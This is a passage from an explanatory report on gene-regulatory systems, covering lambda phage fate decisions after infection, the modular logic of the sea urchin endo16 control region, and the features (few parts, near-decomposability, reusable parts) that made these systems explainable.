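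Later simulations reduce the need to assume that phages act independently. *Stochastic Cellular Fate Decision Making by Multiple Infecting Lambda Phage* gets a similar dependence on MOI from noisy gene expression and a protein threshold. *To Lyse or Not to Lyse* assumes that fate depends on which protein reaches its threshold first. Its curves were nearly the same whether or not the circuit had two stable states, so bistability, which is central to dormancy, may matter little in the first minutes of infection.

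*Cell fate decisions emerge as phages cooperate or compete inside their host (2017)* describes experiments with phages labelled in four colours. It reports that phages cooperate on the way to lysogeny and compete during lysis, and that the two pathways occasionally mix in one cell.

### Replication makes the outcomes diverge

A phage genome starts copying itself within minutes, and a cell that received one phage soon contains many genomes, so it is not obvious how the network could respond to the original number. Coleman, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Bacteriophage Self-Counting in the Presence of Viral Replication*, first studied a mutant phage that cannot replicate, which kept the number of genomes fixed. They counted phage genomes and RNA molecules in the same cells at different times after infection.

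RNA from cro and cII peaked after about 10 minutes and RNA from cI after about 20. The curves had the same shape at every MOI and differed only in height, whereas earlier models had predicted that cells with few and many phages would follow different patterns. RNA from cI rose in proportion to the number of phages, while RNA from cro and cII rose roughly with the square root of that number.

Coleman and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to these data and to measurements from phages that do replicate. In the model, CII activates PRE in a single pulse that ends within about 30 minutes. When two phages infect a cell, it makes enough CI during the pulse to shut down cro and stop replication. If only one phage infects, the cell makes too little CI and replication continues. The number of cro genes then grows, and Cro passes the level needed for lysis after about 50 minutes. By that time the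 cell contains more than 100 extra genomes, but most were made too late to produce CI from PRE.

This explains why establishing lysogeny takes about three or four mutant phages but about two normal ones. It also suggests that a single mutant phage reaches neither outcome because it never makes enough Cro, rather than because it commits to lysis and then fails to carry it out. The model predicts that a phage that replicated fast enough would become dormant even when infecting alone. Coleman and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested this.

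### Can a protease be enough?

Harju, Guessous and colleagues (2026), in *Counting to two*, a preprint, ask how little a phage needs for its fate to depend on the MOI. Their model has one protein for lysis and one for lysogeny, and the first to reach a threshold wins. Early on, RNA accumulates in proportion to time. Each RNA molecule produces protein continuously, so the amount of protein grows with the square of time:

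p ≈ ½·k_tx·k_tr·g·t²

Here g is the concentration of phage genomes, k_tx the rate of transcription and k_tr the rate of translation (making protein from RNA). Adding a second phage doubles the amount of each protein, so both reach their thresholds sooner by the same factor and the same protein is still first.

Now suppose that a host enzyme such as FtsH destroys the lysogenic protein at a rate k_p. After a time of about 1/k_p, destruction nearly keeps pace with production, and the protein grows only in proportion to time:

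p ≈ k_tx·k_tr·g·t / k_p

Doubling g now halves the time the lysogenic protein takes to reach its threshold, but divides the lytic protein's time by only √2. The lysogenic protein can therefore reach its threshold after the lytic protein when one phage infects the cell, but before it when two do.

Their published rates make this concrete. The lysogenic gene produces 5.2 RNA molecules per minute and the lytic gene 2.2, both per phage genome. Each RNA makes 3.5 per cent of a threshold's worth of protein per minute, and the lysogenic protein has a half-life of one minute. If we leave out the slow breakdown of RNA, the equations give these times to reach the threshold:

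| Phages | Lytic protein | Lysogenic protein, no protease | Lysogenic protein, with protease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 min | 3.3 min | 5.2 min |
| 2 | 3.6 min | 2.3 min | 3.2 min |

Without the protease, the lysogenic protein is always ahead. With it, the lytic protein is narrowly ahead when one phage infects the cell and behind when two do. Adding RNA breakdown widens the lytic protein's lead for one phage to about 0.7 minutes.

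To estimate the number of phages at which the outcome changes, Harju and colleagues note that the two curves cross after a time of about 1/k_p. They then ask what concentration of genomes would bring the lytic protein to its threshold at that moment, and find

g ∝ k_p² / (k_tx·k_tr)

Because the protease rate is squared, a 30 per cent drop in protease activity cuts the required concentration by about half (0.7² = 0.49). One phage would then be enough to change the outcome, instead of two, and lysogeny would become the usual result. Starvation and other stresses may reduce the protease available to destroy the phage's proteins, so the model could also explain why lysogeny is more common in stressed cells.

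When Harju and colleagues added random variation to the model, about 40 per cent of single infections ended in lysogeny, against 20 to 40 per cent in experiments. They did not adjust any values to get this result, but not all the values were measured independently. Most of the rates come from the model that Coleman and colleagues fitted to infected cells, and the threshold of 50 protein molecules comes from earlier models, including the one by Arkin and colleagues. The threshold does not affect the average times in the table, because the translation rate scales with it, but it does affect how much those times vary by chance. The 40 per cent therefore depends partly on an assumed number.

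A bigger difficulty is that the model keeps the number of genomes constant. It should therefore fit the non-replicating mutant better than the normal phage, but that mutant needs three or four phages for lysogeny, and in the model two are enough. The two groups also disagree about timing. According to Harju and colleagues, a second phage makes no difference if it arrives after the first protein has reached its threshold, about five minutes into a single infection. In the model of Coleman and colleagues, it can matter for as long as CII activates PRE, up to about 30 minutes. Delaying the second phage by 10 or 15 minutes in an experiment could help decide between them.

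### CII or copies of cI?

Researchers still disagree about what changes when a second phage arrives, a question that underlies these models. The more common view is that the amount of CII changes, because more phages make more CII and also more CIII, which protects CII from FtsH. The lysogenic protein in Harju and colleagues' model behaves much like CII, and St-Pierre reports that CII activity predicts a cell's fate almost perfectly. *Analysis of Infection Time Courses Shows CII Levels Determine the Frequency*, a study of the related phage 186, adds that MOI, nutrition, temperature and cell size are all thought to act by changing how fast host enzymes destroy CII.

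The other view is that CII mostly opens a time window in which each phage makes a similar amount of CI, so total CI is roughly proportional to the number of cI gene copies. Coleman and colleagues' evidence favours this view, because cI RNA rose only in proportion to the number of phages. It should have risen faster if CII responded sensitively to that number. The amount of cII RNA may be a poor guide to the amount of CII protein, because CIII acts after the protein is made. But they also measured new cI RNA at individual phage genomes, which reflects CII's activity, and this too changed little with MOI.

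St-Pierre's finding doesn't settle the matter. CII could predict which cells become lysogens because every lysogen needs it, even if the number of cI genes explains why infection by two phages differs from infection by one. Both accounts may also be partly right. Golding and colleagues list them as competing hypotheses without choosing between them.

### Noise or something nobody has measured?

Golding thinks biologists have been too quick to call these differences random. A probability curve can describe how cells behave without explaining why, and it may discourage people from looking for the cause. He suggests measuring each infected cell's growth rate and stage in the division cycle, and tracking where the phage's DNA goes. In his view, the familiar account of lambda is complete only at the resolution of the genetic and biochemical methods that produced it, and newer single-cell methods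 keep revealing behaviour it doesn't include.

The evidence so far partly supports him. Cell size and phage number were once hidden variables, and measuring them explained part of the noise. Zeng and colleagues express the gain as a Hill coefficient, which measures how steeply a response rises. It was about 1 for whole cells and about 2 for single phages, so the range of conditions in which both fates are common shrank considerably. But if the outcome were fully determined, the curve would jump from 0 to 100 per cent, and their formula still gives a median-sized cell with one phage a 42 per cent chance of surviving as a lysogen.

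Harju and colleagues show that chance in making a few dozen protein molecules could produce about this much uncertainty. By Baetu's standard, this is evidence that noise is sufficient to cause the uncertainty, but not that it does. Unmeasured differences between cells could produce the same curve. The practical way to distinguish the two explanations is to measure more about each cell before infection and see whether the predictions keep improving.

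### What can be predicted

The system has many parts, and researchers have known the main ones for decades. They are less sure what many of the connections between them do, and they have not agreed on how several phage genomes in one cell could behave separately. Several host enzymes and signalling molecules also affect whether the cell dies, in ways that are still poorly understood.

Models of infection rely less on independently measured values than models of dormancy do. Ackers and colleagues could take CI's binding energies from experiments on purified molecules, whereas the models of infection depend on rates fitted to infected cells and on thresholds that nobody has measured directly. The infection models also include only lysis and lysogeny, but in Zeng and colleagues' experiments, 81 per cent of cells with ten or more phages stopped growing, which is neither.

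Some predictions of new interventions have succeeded, most notably in the dnaJ experiment. Others have not been tested, including Harju and colleagues' claim about a 30 per cent loss of protease activity. Their model also predicts that the rate of lysogeny levels off below 100 per cent however many phages infect a cell, while Zeng and colleagues found that it approached 100 per cent among cells that entered either lysis or lysogeny.

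These groups altered whole phages or infected altered hosts, and they assembled the network from separate parts only in mathematical models. Those models can give useful odds of cell death when the cell's size and the number of infecting phages are known, but for a single phage in an average cell the odds are still close to even.

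## How was the control region of the sea urchin gene endo16 decoded?

The lac operon and phage lambda both work inside a single bacterial cell, but an animal gene's control region has to limit where in the body the gene is active as well as when. Biologists have analysed one ordinary example, the gene endo16 of the purple sea urchin, in unusual depth. It encodes a large protein that midgut cells secrete. About 20 hours after fertilisation, the embryo is a hollow ball and endo16 is active in the vegetal plate, a disc of cells at its lower end. The plate then folds inwards to form a primitive gut, and the gene stays active throughout this gut. By 72 hours the gene is active only in the midgut, at a higher level in each cell than before.

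### Cutting the region into pieces

Eric Davidson's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology had found that the 2,300 DNA letters just before the gene are enough to reproduce this pattern. The group mapped more than 30 sites in this stretch that 13 proteins bind specifically. There are also over 20 sites for SpGCF1, a common protein that can stick to copies of itself and so fold the DNA into loops. The sites lie in clusters. Yuh and Davidson (1996), in *Modular cis-regulatory organization of Endo16*, used enzymes that cut DNA at particular sequences to divide the region into seven pieces, mostly at the gaps between clusters. They lettered the pieces from G, the farthest from the gene, to A, the nearest. Pieces D and C work only as a unit, so the region has six working parts, or modules.

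To find out what a module does, the researchers joined it to a reporter, a gene whose product is easy to detect, in this case an enzyme called CAT. They injected about 1,500 copies of the DNA into each fertilised egg and let the embryos grow. They then stained embryos for CAT's RNA to see which cells had switched the reporter on, and measured the enzyme in batches of 100 embryos to see how strongly. The injected DNA usually enters a single cell nucleus of the early embryo, at random, so only that cell's descendants carry it. About 70 per cent of embryos show any stain. The researchers built 38 combinations of modules and promoters.

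The table gives their results at 48 hours for some of these combinations, as percentages of the stained embryos. An embryo can have stain in more than one place.

| Modules attached to the reporter | Gut | Ectoderm (future skin) | Skeleton-forming cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 97 | 6 | 4 |
| A | 95 | 12 | 6 |
| B | 89 | 19 | 13 |
| G | 94 | 12 | 6 |
| G, B and A | 94 | 15 | 9 |
| G, B and A, plus F | 99 | 6 | 10 |
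| G, B and A, plus E | 94 | 4 | 30 |
| G, B and A, plus DC | 94 | 26 | 1 |

Modules A, B and G each switch the reporter on in the gut, but alone or together they also switch it on in neighbouring tissues. Adding F or E represses it in the ectoderm, and adding DC represses it in the skeleton-forming cells. Some of these differences are based on few embryos. When F was added, for example, ectoderm staining fell from 24 of 159 stained embryos to 4 of 68. Total enzyme output also fell by about half when the researchers added any one of the three repressing modules, which supports the finding.

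### How module A combines the others

Of the three activating modules, module A has an output that peaks at about 40 hours and then declines. Module B produces little until 60 hours and then rises steeply. Module G is weak throughout and mainly boosts the other two.

Yuh, Moore and Davidson (1996), in *Quantitative functional interrelations*, worked out how these outputs combine. They measured each module alone and in combination at five time points between 20 and 72 hours. A single set of seven constructs took about 3,500 normally developed embryos. Both the CAT enzyme and its RNA have half-lives of about 40 minutes or less in the embryo, so the amount of enzyme tracks the current rate of transcription.

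They then tried three formulas for the output of A and B together: a constant times B's output, a constant times the sum of the two outputs, and a constant times their product. The first fitted far better than the others, with a constant of 4.2. So when A is next to B, A's own early peak disappears and A multiplies B's output. The researchers inferred that the multiplying must depend on different sites from the one behind A's early activity. To test this, they mutated the early-activity site, and B's output was still amplified almost exactly as before.

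Another test replaced endo16's own promoter with one from the virus SV40. Single modules produced only about a tenth as much enzyme with it, and the effects of A and B now multiplied. The endo16 promoter fragment contains two sites for a protein the researchers called CG, and they suspected that these sites caused the difference. When they inserted the two sites beside the viral promoter, module A drove that promoter almost exactly as strongly as it drives endo16's own. This confirmed a prediction about DNA that no sea urchin has, so it is good evidence that they had identified the right sites.

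Repression also works mainly through A. When the researchers attached several repressing modules to A alone, output fell by a factor of 5 to 12, but the same modules changed the output of B or G by no more than about twofold. Istrail and Peter (2019), in *How Does the Regulatory Genome Work?*, write that the repressing modules have no effect without A. In the original data, however, the three repressing modules joined directly to the bare promoter together cut its already low output to about a tenth, so they can act without A to some extent.

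### The 1998 model and a mutated site

Yuh, Bolouri and Davidson (1998), in *Genomic Cis-Regulatory Logic*, turned module A into a calculation. The module has seven binding sites, called Otx, P, Z and CG1 to CG4. Two quantities that change over time enter the calculation: the activity that the protein Otx produces at its site, and the activity that arrives from modules B and G. For any cell at any moment, the steps are as follows:

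1. Take the activity of B and G. If CG1 and P are both intact, double it. If either is missing, set it to zero.
2. If the result is zero, use the activity from the Otx site instead.
3. If a repressing module is active in this cell and Z is intact, set the result to zero.
4. If CG2, CG3 and CG4 are all intact, double the result.

The two doublings account for the factor of about four measured in 1996.

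Suppose that in a midgut cell late in development module B supplies 10 units of activity and the Otx site 1 unit, with no repressor present. The intact gene produces 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 units. If CG1 is mutated, the first step gives zero, so the gene uses the Otx activity instead and the output is 1 × 2 = 2 units. Module A would produce the same amount by itself, so changing a few DNA letters in A has the same effect as deleting module B. Mutating CG2 instead leaves 20 units, half the normal output. Mutating Z changes nothing in this cell, but it would let the gene be expressed in the ectoderm, where it should be off.

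Measurements agree with the CG1 case. Bolouri and Davidson (2002), in *Modeling DNA Sequence-Based cis-Regulatory Gene Networks*, report that constructs with a mutated CG1 or P site behave as if module B were absent. But the rules came from mutating these sites, so agreement on single mutants mostly shows that the rules summarise the experiments correctly. Predictions of results the researchers had not yet seen are better evidence, and the model soon produced one.

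### The handover from module A to module B

In early development Otx activates endo16, but because Otx is active across much of the embryo, the gene needs repressors to keep it off in the ectoderm and skeleton. Module B's main activator, which binds a site called UI, is apparently present only in the gut, so the gene no longer needs the repressors once B takes control. In *Cis-regulatory logic in the endo16 gene*, Yuh, Bolouri and Davidson (2001) predicted from their model that the control region must contain a switch that transfers control from module A to module B. They then confirmed this by experiment and identified the sites responsible.

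The extended model covers 17 binding sites in A and B. SpGCF1 binds five of them and nine other proteins bind the remaining twelve. Two sites in B, CY and CB1, together double the activity from UI. B can affect A only if a third site, CB2, is intact along with CG1 and P. When the researchers changed a few letters in CB2, the late rise in expression disappeared.

The switch depends on a site called R. The contribution from Otx drops to zero if R is occupied, the activity from UI exceeds a threshold, and B is properly linked to A. With R mutated, the output should be the sum of the two modules' outputs, and experiments gave this result. Output was much higher than normal when Otx was most active, and it returned to normal later, once the Otx activity had faded anyway.

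Bolouri and Davidson admit that the rule for R is "abstract", since it doesn't explain how a protein at R could silence Otx. They suggest that the R protein might have a part that interferes with Otx and is exposed only when the UI protein is next to it. The R rule is a clear example of Craver's warning that words such as "inhibit" can hide a gap in an explanation, although Bolouri and Davidson pointed out the gap themselves.

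Yeo, Wong and colleagues (2007), in *Sequential Logic Model Deciphers Dynamic Transcriptional Control of Gene Expressions*, tested how much of this detail is necessary. They sorted endo16's output into four levels and treated UI, R and Otx as either on or off. Their model was meant to determine the next output level from the present level and the three inputs. But in the R mutant, the same starting level and inputs led to a drop between 50 and 61 hours and to no change between 74 and 80 hours. Yeo and colleagues concluded that the model needs additional binding sites for the earlier period. The strength of the inputs may also matter, as it does in the 2001 model, in which case treating them as on or off may have discarded the difference between the two periods.

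### From one gene to a network

Endo16 is at the end of a chain of control, since its protein does not control other genes. The proteins that control endo16 are made by genes with their own control regions, and the chain continues back to the egg. Biologists call a set of genes connected in this way a gene regulatory network. Davidson's group mapped the network that forms the sea urchin's gut, skeleton and other inner tissues during the first 30 hours, which contains about 50 transcription factors and signalling molecules. They disrupted each regulator in turn and recorded the effect on all the others.

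The network starts with proteins that the mother put into the egg. *From Genes to Gonads*, a recent review, describes one of its best-known steps. In a few cells at the embryo's lower end, the repressor Pmar1 blocks the gene for another repressor, HesC, which keeps the skeleton programme off elsewhere. The programme therefore turns on in these cells. They also carry a signalling molecule, Delta, on their surface. Delta activates a receptor called Notch in the neighbouring cells, which then become other inner tissues.

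Istrail and Peter work through what happens in those neighbouring cells. Delta turns on a gene called gcm. Its protein turns on gatae, whose protein turns on six1/2, and the proteins of gcm and six1/2 together keep gcm on. If each step takes an hour, a four-hour signal leaves all three genes on permanently, while a one-hour signal turns them on only briefly. By the same rules, the signal must last at least three hours to leave them on permanently, because gcm must still be on when six1/2 first comes on. When the feedback is removed from the simulation, all three genes go off after any signal ends, so the circuit needs the feedback to give the embryo a memory of the signal.

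Peter, Faure and Davidson (2012), in *Predictive computation of genomic logic processing functions in embryonic development*, built a model of this kind for the whole network. It is Boolean, so every gene is either on or off. If disrupting either A or B strongly reduces gene C's expression, the rule for C is "A and B". Almost every connection has the same three-hour delay, the estimated time from the start of one gene's transcription until there is enough protein to affect the next gene. Bolouri and Davidson had calculated this delay independently, using the rates at which sea urchin cells make RNA and protein at 15°C. The modellers also supplied the maternal proteins and the changing arrangement of cells in the embryo as inputs.

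From those starting conditions, the model calculated which genes would be on in each region over the 30 hours. *Brief Notes on the Meaning of a Genomic Control System* (Davidson, 2014) reports that the model predicted all of the spatial pattern of regulatory gene activity and almost all of its timing. Some genes came on or went off at a different hour in the model than in the embryo. The researchers could easily have improved the fit by choosing a different delay for each connection, so it is impressive that one delay, calculated in advance, worked for nearly all of them.

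### How complete is complete?

In slides for a talk at KITP, a physics institute in California, Davidson proposed measuring a network model's completeness by how accurately it predicts changes in gene expression over time and space. This is close to Baetu's sufficiency test. Istrail and Peter think the 2012 model passed, and conclude that "it is possible to obtain a complete explanation for developmental gene activity". *Self-Organization and Genomic Causality in Models of Morphogenesis*, a review that compares genetic accounts of development with others, calls it almost complete.

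The claim is fair for on-and-off patterns in this part of the embryo during these 30 hours, but not much beyond that. The researchers gave the model the cells' positions, so it explains which genes each cell expresses but not how the embryo takes its shape. They derived its rules from disrupted embryos and tested them on undisturbed ones, so the test was partly independent. But they could still have missed a regulator that was present in all the experiments, as Jacob and Monod missed CRP.

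Caltech's announcement, *A model for development* (2012), quotes no such doubts and reports Davidson's view that a complete model of the embryo was only a matter of time, effort and resources. Since then the list of genes has grown. *Contrasting the development of larval and adult body plans*, a study of how sea urchin life cycles evolved, uses a list of 192 genes for the whole embryonic network. *Developmental gene regulatory network connections predicted by machine learning* says computational tools are urgently needed to help fill the gaps in existing networks.

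*An Integrated Canonical and Non-Canonical Wnt Signaling Network* (2025) notes that four of the network's gut-forming genes regulate one another in a very similar way in sea stars, whose lineage split from that of sea urchins about 550 million years ago. But *Exploring Biomineralization in Echinoderms* (2026) notes that biologists have tested the causal links in only a few sea urchin species, and cautions against assuming that the skeleton network works the same way in all their relatives.

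Biologists still use the method that began with endo16. *Deep homology of a brachyury cis-regulatory syntax* describes experiments in which researchers attached one module of the sea urchin gene brachyury to a reporter and mutated the module's binding sites. Losing two sites for Ets proteins weakened early expression in the future gut, while losing two sites for the protein Foxh1 weakened it later. The module was also active in parts of the ectoderm, but its pattern there differed from the gene's own, so other modules must be involved.

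### Logic or chemistry?

Unlike the lac operon model, the endo16 model contains no binding energies or counts of proteins per cell. Its inputs over time come from measurements of enzyme in embryos, and its doublings describe what happened when binding sites were missing. In 1996 many of the proteins were uncharacterised and known mainly by where they bound. The group later identified the UI protein as the transcription factor Brn1/2/4, but the model had worked equally well without that information.

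Bolouri and Davidson defend this as the right level of description, arguing that one has to understand the overall logic of the control functions to explain why development happens as it does. In their view, treating control DNA as a string of binding sites, or as a platform on which proteins assemble into machines, does not explain this. The same logic could come from different chemistry. For example, the proteins at CY and CB1 might double B's activity by helping the UI protein to bind, or by forming a better surface for some further protein. The rule holds either way, and it gives biochemists a hypothesis to test, because proteins whose sites work only together may touch each other.

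On-or-off rules might also suffice for a physical reason. The proteins at most of the sites seem to be present in excess all the time, so an intact site is nearly always occupied. Only a few proteins, including Otx and the one at UI, vary enough for their amounts to matter, and the endo16 model treats those amounts as continuous. *The regulatory genome and the computer* claims that the functions of control modules reduce to AND, OR and NOT, but the endo16 model also doubles quantities and compares one with a threshold. Bolouri and Davidson themselves wrote that neither endo16 nor gene networks are really Boolean.

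Istrail and Peter also argue that, because feedback circuits like the one around gcm appear in many developing tissues with different proteins, the behaviour must come from how the genes are connected and not from the properties of particular molecules. The engineered toggle is a counterexample, since the same wiring gives a memory only when the repressors bind cooperatively. A Boolean model cannot show this difference because it represents every response as a sharp step. That seems to be right for the sea urchin, but only because the molecules there have suitable properties.

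The endo16 model predicts what happens when someone destroys a site. It doesn't predict what happens when a mutation makes a site bind half as tightly, or when the embryo has a tenth of the usual amount of a protein. The formula for simple repression predicts the effects of such partial changes well. Someone who wants to know why the gut forms where it does may never need those predictions, but someone who wants to predict the effect of an arbitrary change to the DNA will. Istrail and Peter concede that biologists cannot yet tell from sequence alone which DNA is regulatory.

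### The four tests

Researchers have mapped the binding sites across the whole control region and know what nearly every site in modules A and B does, but the model treats each repressing module as a single unit that is either on or off. No one yet knows how the protein at R silences Otx.

The endo16 model does worst on the second test, calculation from independently measured values. It takes the time courses of its main activators from the same kind of reporter experiment whose results it calculates, and the factor of 4.2 is fitted. The model can derive the output of a combination from the outputs of its parts, which is an achievement, but it cannot derive the parts' outputs themselves. The network model does somewhat better because its three-hour delay was calculated independently.

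Endo16 does best on predicting new interventions. The internal switch and the effect of moving the CG sites to a viral promoter were both predictions that could have failed. However, they concern changes to the DNA, not to the amounts of the proteins.

The intact 2,300-letter region reproduces the gene's normal expression pattern when attached to a reporter, but this shows little about how the region works. Yuh and Davidson's 38 constructs are more informative because they restored the pattern step by step, adding activating modules first and repressing modules afterward. However, the living embryo supplied all of the proteins in each experiment.

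## What made these systems explainable, and how typical are they?

Biologists have explained the lac operon, lambda's dormancy switch and endo16 much more fully than most genes, partly through skill and patience and partly because these three systems had features that made them easier to analyze. How much anyone can infer from them about the rest of the cell, or about neural networks, depends on how common those features are.

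The seven conditions below come from comparing the cases, not from any published list.

1. Researchers could identify the units before they had the explanation.
2. A few parts carry most of the effect.
3. Researchers can alter each part alone and read out the result.
4. A piece behaves much the same outside its usual surroundings.
5. Researchers had stated the behaviour to be explained, and could measure it, in advance.
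6. Fast steps settle before slow ones, so simple calculations work.
7. Identical copies of the system let results accumulate for decades.

None of the three systems meets all seven conditions, and several of the longest arguments about them concern a point where a condition fails.

### Units that existed before the explanation

To explain a system from its parts, scientists first have to divide it up. Bechtel and Richardson, in *Discovering Complexity*, describe two strategies that life scientists use. In decomposition, they separate a system into functions and structures. In localisation, they assign particular functions to particular structures. Either strategy can fail, because a system may not have one structure for each function that a scientist thinks of.

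*Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) describes James Watt's governor for steam engines. The engine's flywheel turns a spindle with two hinged arms. As the wheel speeds up, the arms swing outwards and begin to close the steam valve, which slows the wheel again. A programmer controlling the engine would probably write separate steps to measure the speed, compare it with a target and calculate a correction. The governor's parts don't correspond to those steps, although each part has a job. One discovers these jobs by examining the parts rather than by dividing up the task beforehand.

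Biologists studying gene switches rarely had this difficulty, because genetics and chemistry supplied the units. Monod's group could assign the constitutive mutations to a gene, i, before anyone knew whether its product was RNA or protein. Davidson's group mapped more than 30 protein-binding sites in endo16's control region and then asked what each cluster did. They had to correct their first division, since pieces D and C work only together, but they could see the error because they tested the pieces separately. The operator is a partial exception. Jacob's group inferred it from the behaviour it was supposed to explain, although each operator mutation still had a position on the DNA.

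Each of these systems also came with a well-defined problem. Monod knew which sugar to add and which enzyme to measure years before he knew how the two were connected. Researchers studying lambda could count the cells that burst and those that survived, and Davidson's group could see where and when endo16 was active.

### How few parts?

With O1 as the only operator, about ten LacI molecules cut the gene's output to less than 5 per cent of its maximum, so one protein acting at one site can block most of the gene's output. The natural operon is more complicated because DNA looping adds much more repression, except in strains that overproduce LacI. Experimenters often used such strains, in which a single operator accounts for nearly all the repression, so the operon looked simpler than it was.

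According to Bechtel, explanations often start out too simple. Scientists first credit a whole activity to one component, as Paul Broca did in 1861 when he attributed articulate speech to one area of the brain. They then divide the activity among several components, and later find feedback between them. Bechtel thinks the simple start is useful because new evidence readily shows what is wrong with it. The explanation of the lac operon followed this path only roughly. Jacob and Monod's model had no activators, and later models added CRP and the loops. But Novick and Weiner had already described the all-or-none response in 1957, before the operon model.

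A model with few changing inputs works well for Endo16 even though 13 kinds of protein bind to its control region, because only a few of those proteins vary much during development.

### Changing one part at a time

A bacterium with a broken lac operon still grows on glucose, and a bacterium that has lost lambda is healthy. Geneticists could therefore break almost any part of either system and still have living cells to study. This is much harder with genes that a cell needs to survive. Davidson's group avoided the problem by attaching altered control regions to a reporter gene, which left the embryo's own endo16 gene intact.

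Such experiments are harder to interpret when one part does two jobs. For example, the early mutations in lambda's OR3 site disturbed the binding of both Cro and CI, so they could not settle the argument over Cro's role.

### Near-decomposability

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) describes a property that makes it easier to study part of a system separately and calculate what that part does. Simon, who worked on organisations, human problem-solving and early artificial intelligence, called a system complex if it has many parts that interact in a way that is not simple, so that the behaviour of the whole is hard to infer even from full knowledge of the parts. He argued that such systems are usually hierarchies, made of subsystems that have subsystems of their own.

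Subsystems help only if they are fairly independent. Athenarium's *Stacking dolls, hierarchies, and complex systems* quotes a later commentary in which Mie Augier and Simon call a system nearly decomposable when interaction within its components is much denser and faster than interaction between them.

Imagine four water tanks in two pairs. A wide pipe joins the two tanks in each pair, and a narrow pipe joins one tank of the first pair to one tank of the second. Flow through a wide pipe changes the level in each of its tanks at a rate per minute equal to the difference between the two levels. For the narrow pipe, the rate is 1 per cent of the difference. A difference in level within a pair then shrinks by almost two-thirds every half minute, while a difference between the pairs takes about 100 minutes to shrink as much. We can therefore study one pair on its own over a few seconds, and treat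 each pair as a single tank over an hour.

The binding of a repressor to DNA resembles the flow within a pair, and the slow change in the amount of repressor resembles the flow between pairs. In a test tube, half of the CI dimers on OR1 leave within 34 seconds, while a generation of the bacterium in Aurell and colleagues' calculations lasts 34 minutes. A site can therefore empty and fill many times before the amount of CI changes much. This lets a modeller replace the individual binding and unbinding events with one number, the fraction of time the site is occupied, as thermodynamic models do.

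The substitution works for averages but not for rare events. A lysogen leaves dormancy by chance only after bursts of Cro in several successive generations, and the average amount of Cro does not show how often that happens. Modellers could therefore calculate promoter activity in lambda much more accurately than the rate of spontaneous switching.

Simon noted that in most physical and biological systems the parts that interact strongly are also close together. His exceptions were nerve cells and telephone wires, which allow strong, specific interactions over long distances. DNA loops are another exception. In both the lac operon and lambda, biologists at first thought the region next to the promoter was the whole switch, and recognised the distant site's role much later.

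Some philosophers doubt that this way of dividing things up suits living systems. *Decomposing Complexity*, a thesis on biochemical pathways, defends the practice of studying isolated parts but argues that near-decomposability is the wrong kind of modularity to apply to pathways. *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies* goes further, arguing that both strategies fail in most complex biological systems because what the parts do depends on their context and on constraints that apply to the whole. Matthiessen, in *Mechanistic Explanation in Systems Biology*, reports a similar argument that some properties are spread through a whole network and cannot be located in one place.

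Lambda's memory is a property of this sort, since neither CI nor Cro stores anything by itself. We can still explain it from the bottom up, because we can calculate it from what each gene does and how the genes are connected. Critics who disagree ask for more independence between parts than a mechanistic explanation needs. Bechtel requires only that we can say what each component does to a first approximation, and he accepts that components may affect one another heavily. Matthiessen adds that an explanation by mechanism includes how the parts are organised.

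### A switch made from borrowed parts

The toggle switch that Gardner, Cantor and Collins built in 2000 tests this claim, because its parts came from other systems. One version uses LacI from the lac operon and a heat-sensitive form of lambda's CI. Another replaces CI with the repressor of a bacterial tetracycline-resistance gene. A green fluorescent protein shows which state the cell is in. In the version with CI, the inducer IPTG flips the switch one way and a period of warmth flips it back.

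LacI and CI do not regulate each other's genes in nature, so they had not evolved to work as a pair. In the new circuit they still bound their own operators, and released them when the experimenters added the inducer or raised the temperature. Every version of the circuit had two lasting states except one, which used the tetracycline repressor.

This is good evidence that some parts keep their properties outside their usual surroundings, but the evidence is limited. The equations showed Gardner and colleagues what to aim for but did not give the strength of each part. The researchers made several versions with different ribosome binding sites, the sequences that control how much protein a cell makes from each RNA. They also tested the switches only in *E. coli*, where both repressors normally work. In cultured mammalian cells, LacI repressed a gene much more weakly.

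A part works best in a new setting when researchers also move everything it depends on. Module A of endo16 drove a viral promoter at full strength only when two CG sites were moved with it. The piece of lambda that Bednarz and colleagues moved lacked the distant left operator, and it switched much faster than natural lysogens do.

### One virus, two problems

Lambda's dormancy and its choice between lysis and lysogeny after infection involve the same DNA, the same right operator and the same two repressors, but biologists can explain dormancy better. They can predict that a lysogen will remain dormant for thousands of generations, whereas for a single phage in an average cell they can give only close to even odds of lysis or lysogeny. So the parts alone don't determine how well biologists can explain a system. The units were equally familiar in the two cases, and the phages were equally easy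 to copy, but the other five conditions differ.

| Condition | Staying dormant | Choosing a fate after infection |
|---|---|---|
| Few parts carry the effect | CI, Cro and two operator regions | also N, Q, CII, CIII, O, P and host enzymes such as FtsH |
| Each part can change alone | mostly, except at OR3 | a second phage adds a copy of every phage gene |
| Same behaviour elsewhere | two lasting states without the rest of the phage | outcome varies with the cell's size, temperature and stress |
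| Behaviour stated in advance | dormant or not | clear for a culture's average, less so for single cells |
| Fast steps settle first | binding takes seconds, CI changes over generations | RNA, protein and gene copies all change within the first hour |

Modellers had to change their methods because of the last difference. In a lysogen, they can calculate where the system settles. After infection, the outcome depends on which protein builds up first, so they have to track the whole system over time, which requires a production or destruction rate for each step. They get most of those rates by fitting their models to data from infected cells.

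The comparison cannot show which of the five conditions matters most, because they all differ at once, but experiments with a mutant phage provide a clue. Coleman and colleagues' phage could not copy its DNA, so the number of phage genes in each cell stayed fixed and the RNA curves had the same shape at every MOI. Müller-Hill's group had similarly simplified the lac operon by removing two of its operators. In both cases the researchers created a favourable condition that the natural system lacked. They could explain the simplified system well, but still had to work out how to extend the explanation to the natural one.

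### What decades of copies made possible

*E. coli* and lambda make near-perfect copies of themselves, and laboratories can store and exchange them, so a biologist can continue an experiment that someone else began decades earlier. Razo-Mejia and colleagues could predict 17 strains after one fit largely because they already had binding energies and repressor counts for the same strains. Sea urchins reproduce sexually, so no two embryos are quite the same, but Davidson's group could inject identical pieces of DNA into thousands of eggs.

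The copies have to be identical, however. Two groups that used different strains of *E. coli* disagree over whether the lac operon has a memory when the sugar is lactose. Researchers with a long shared history can also still make the same mistake, such as relying on the overproducing strains that concealed the effect of the loops.

### The other promoters of *E. coli*

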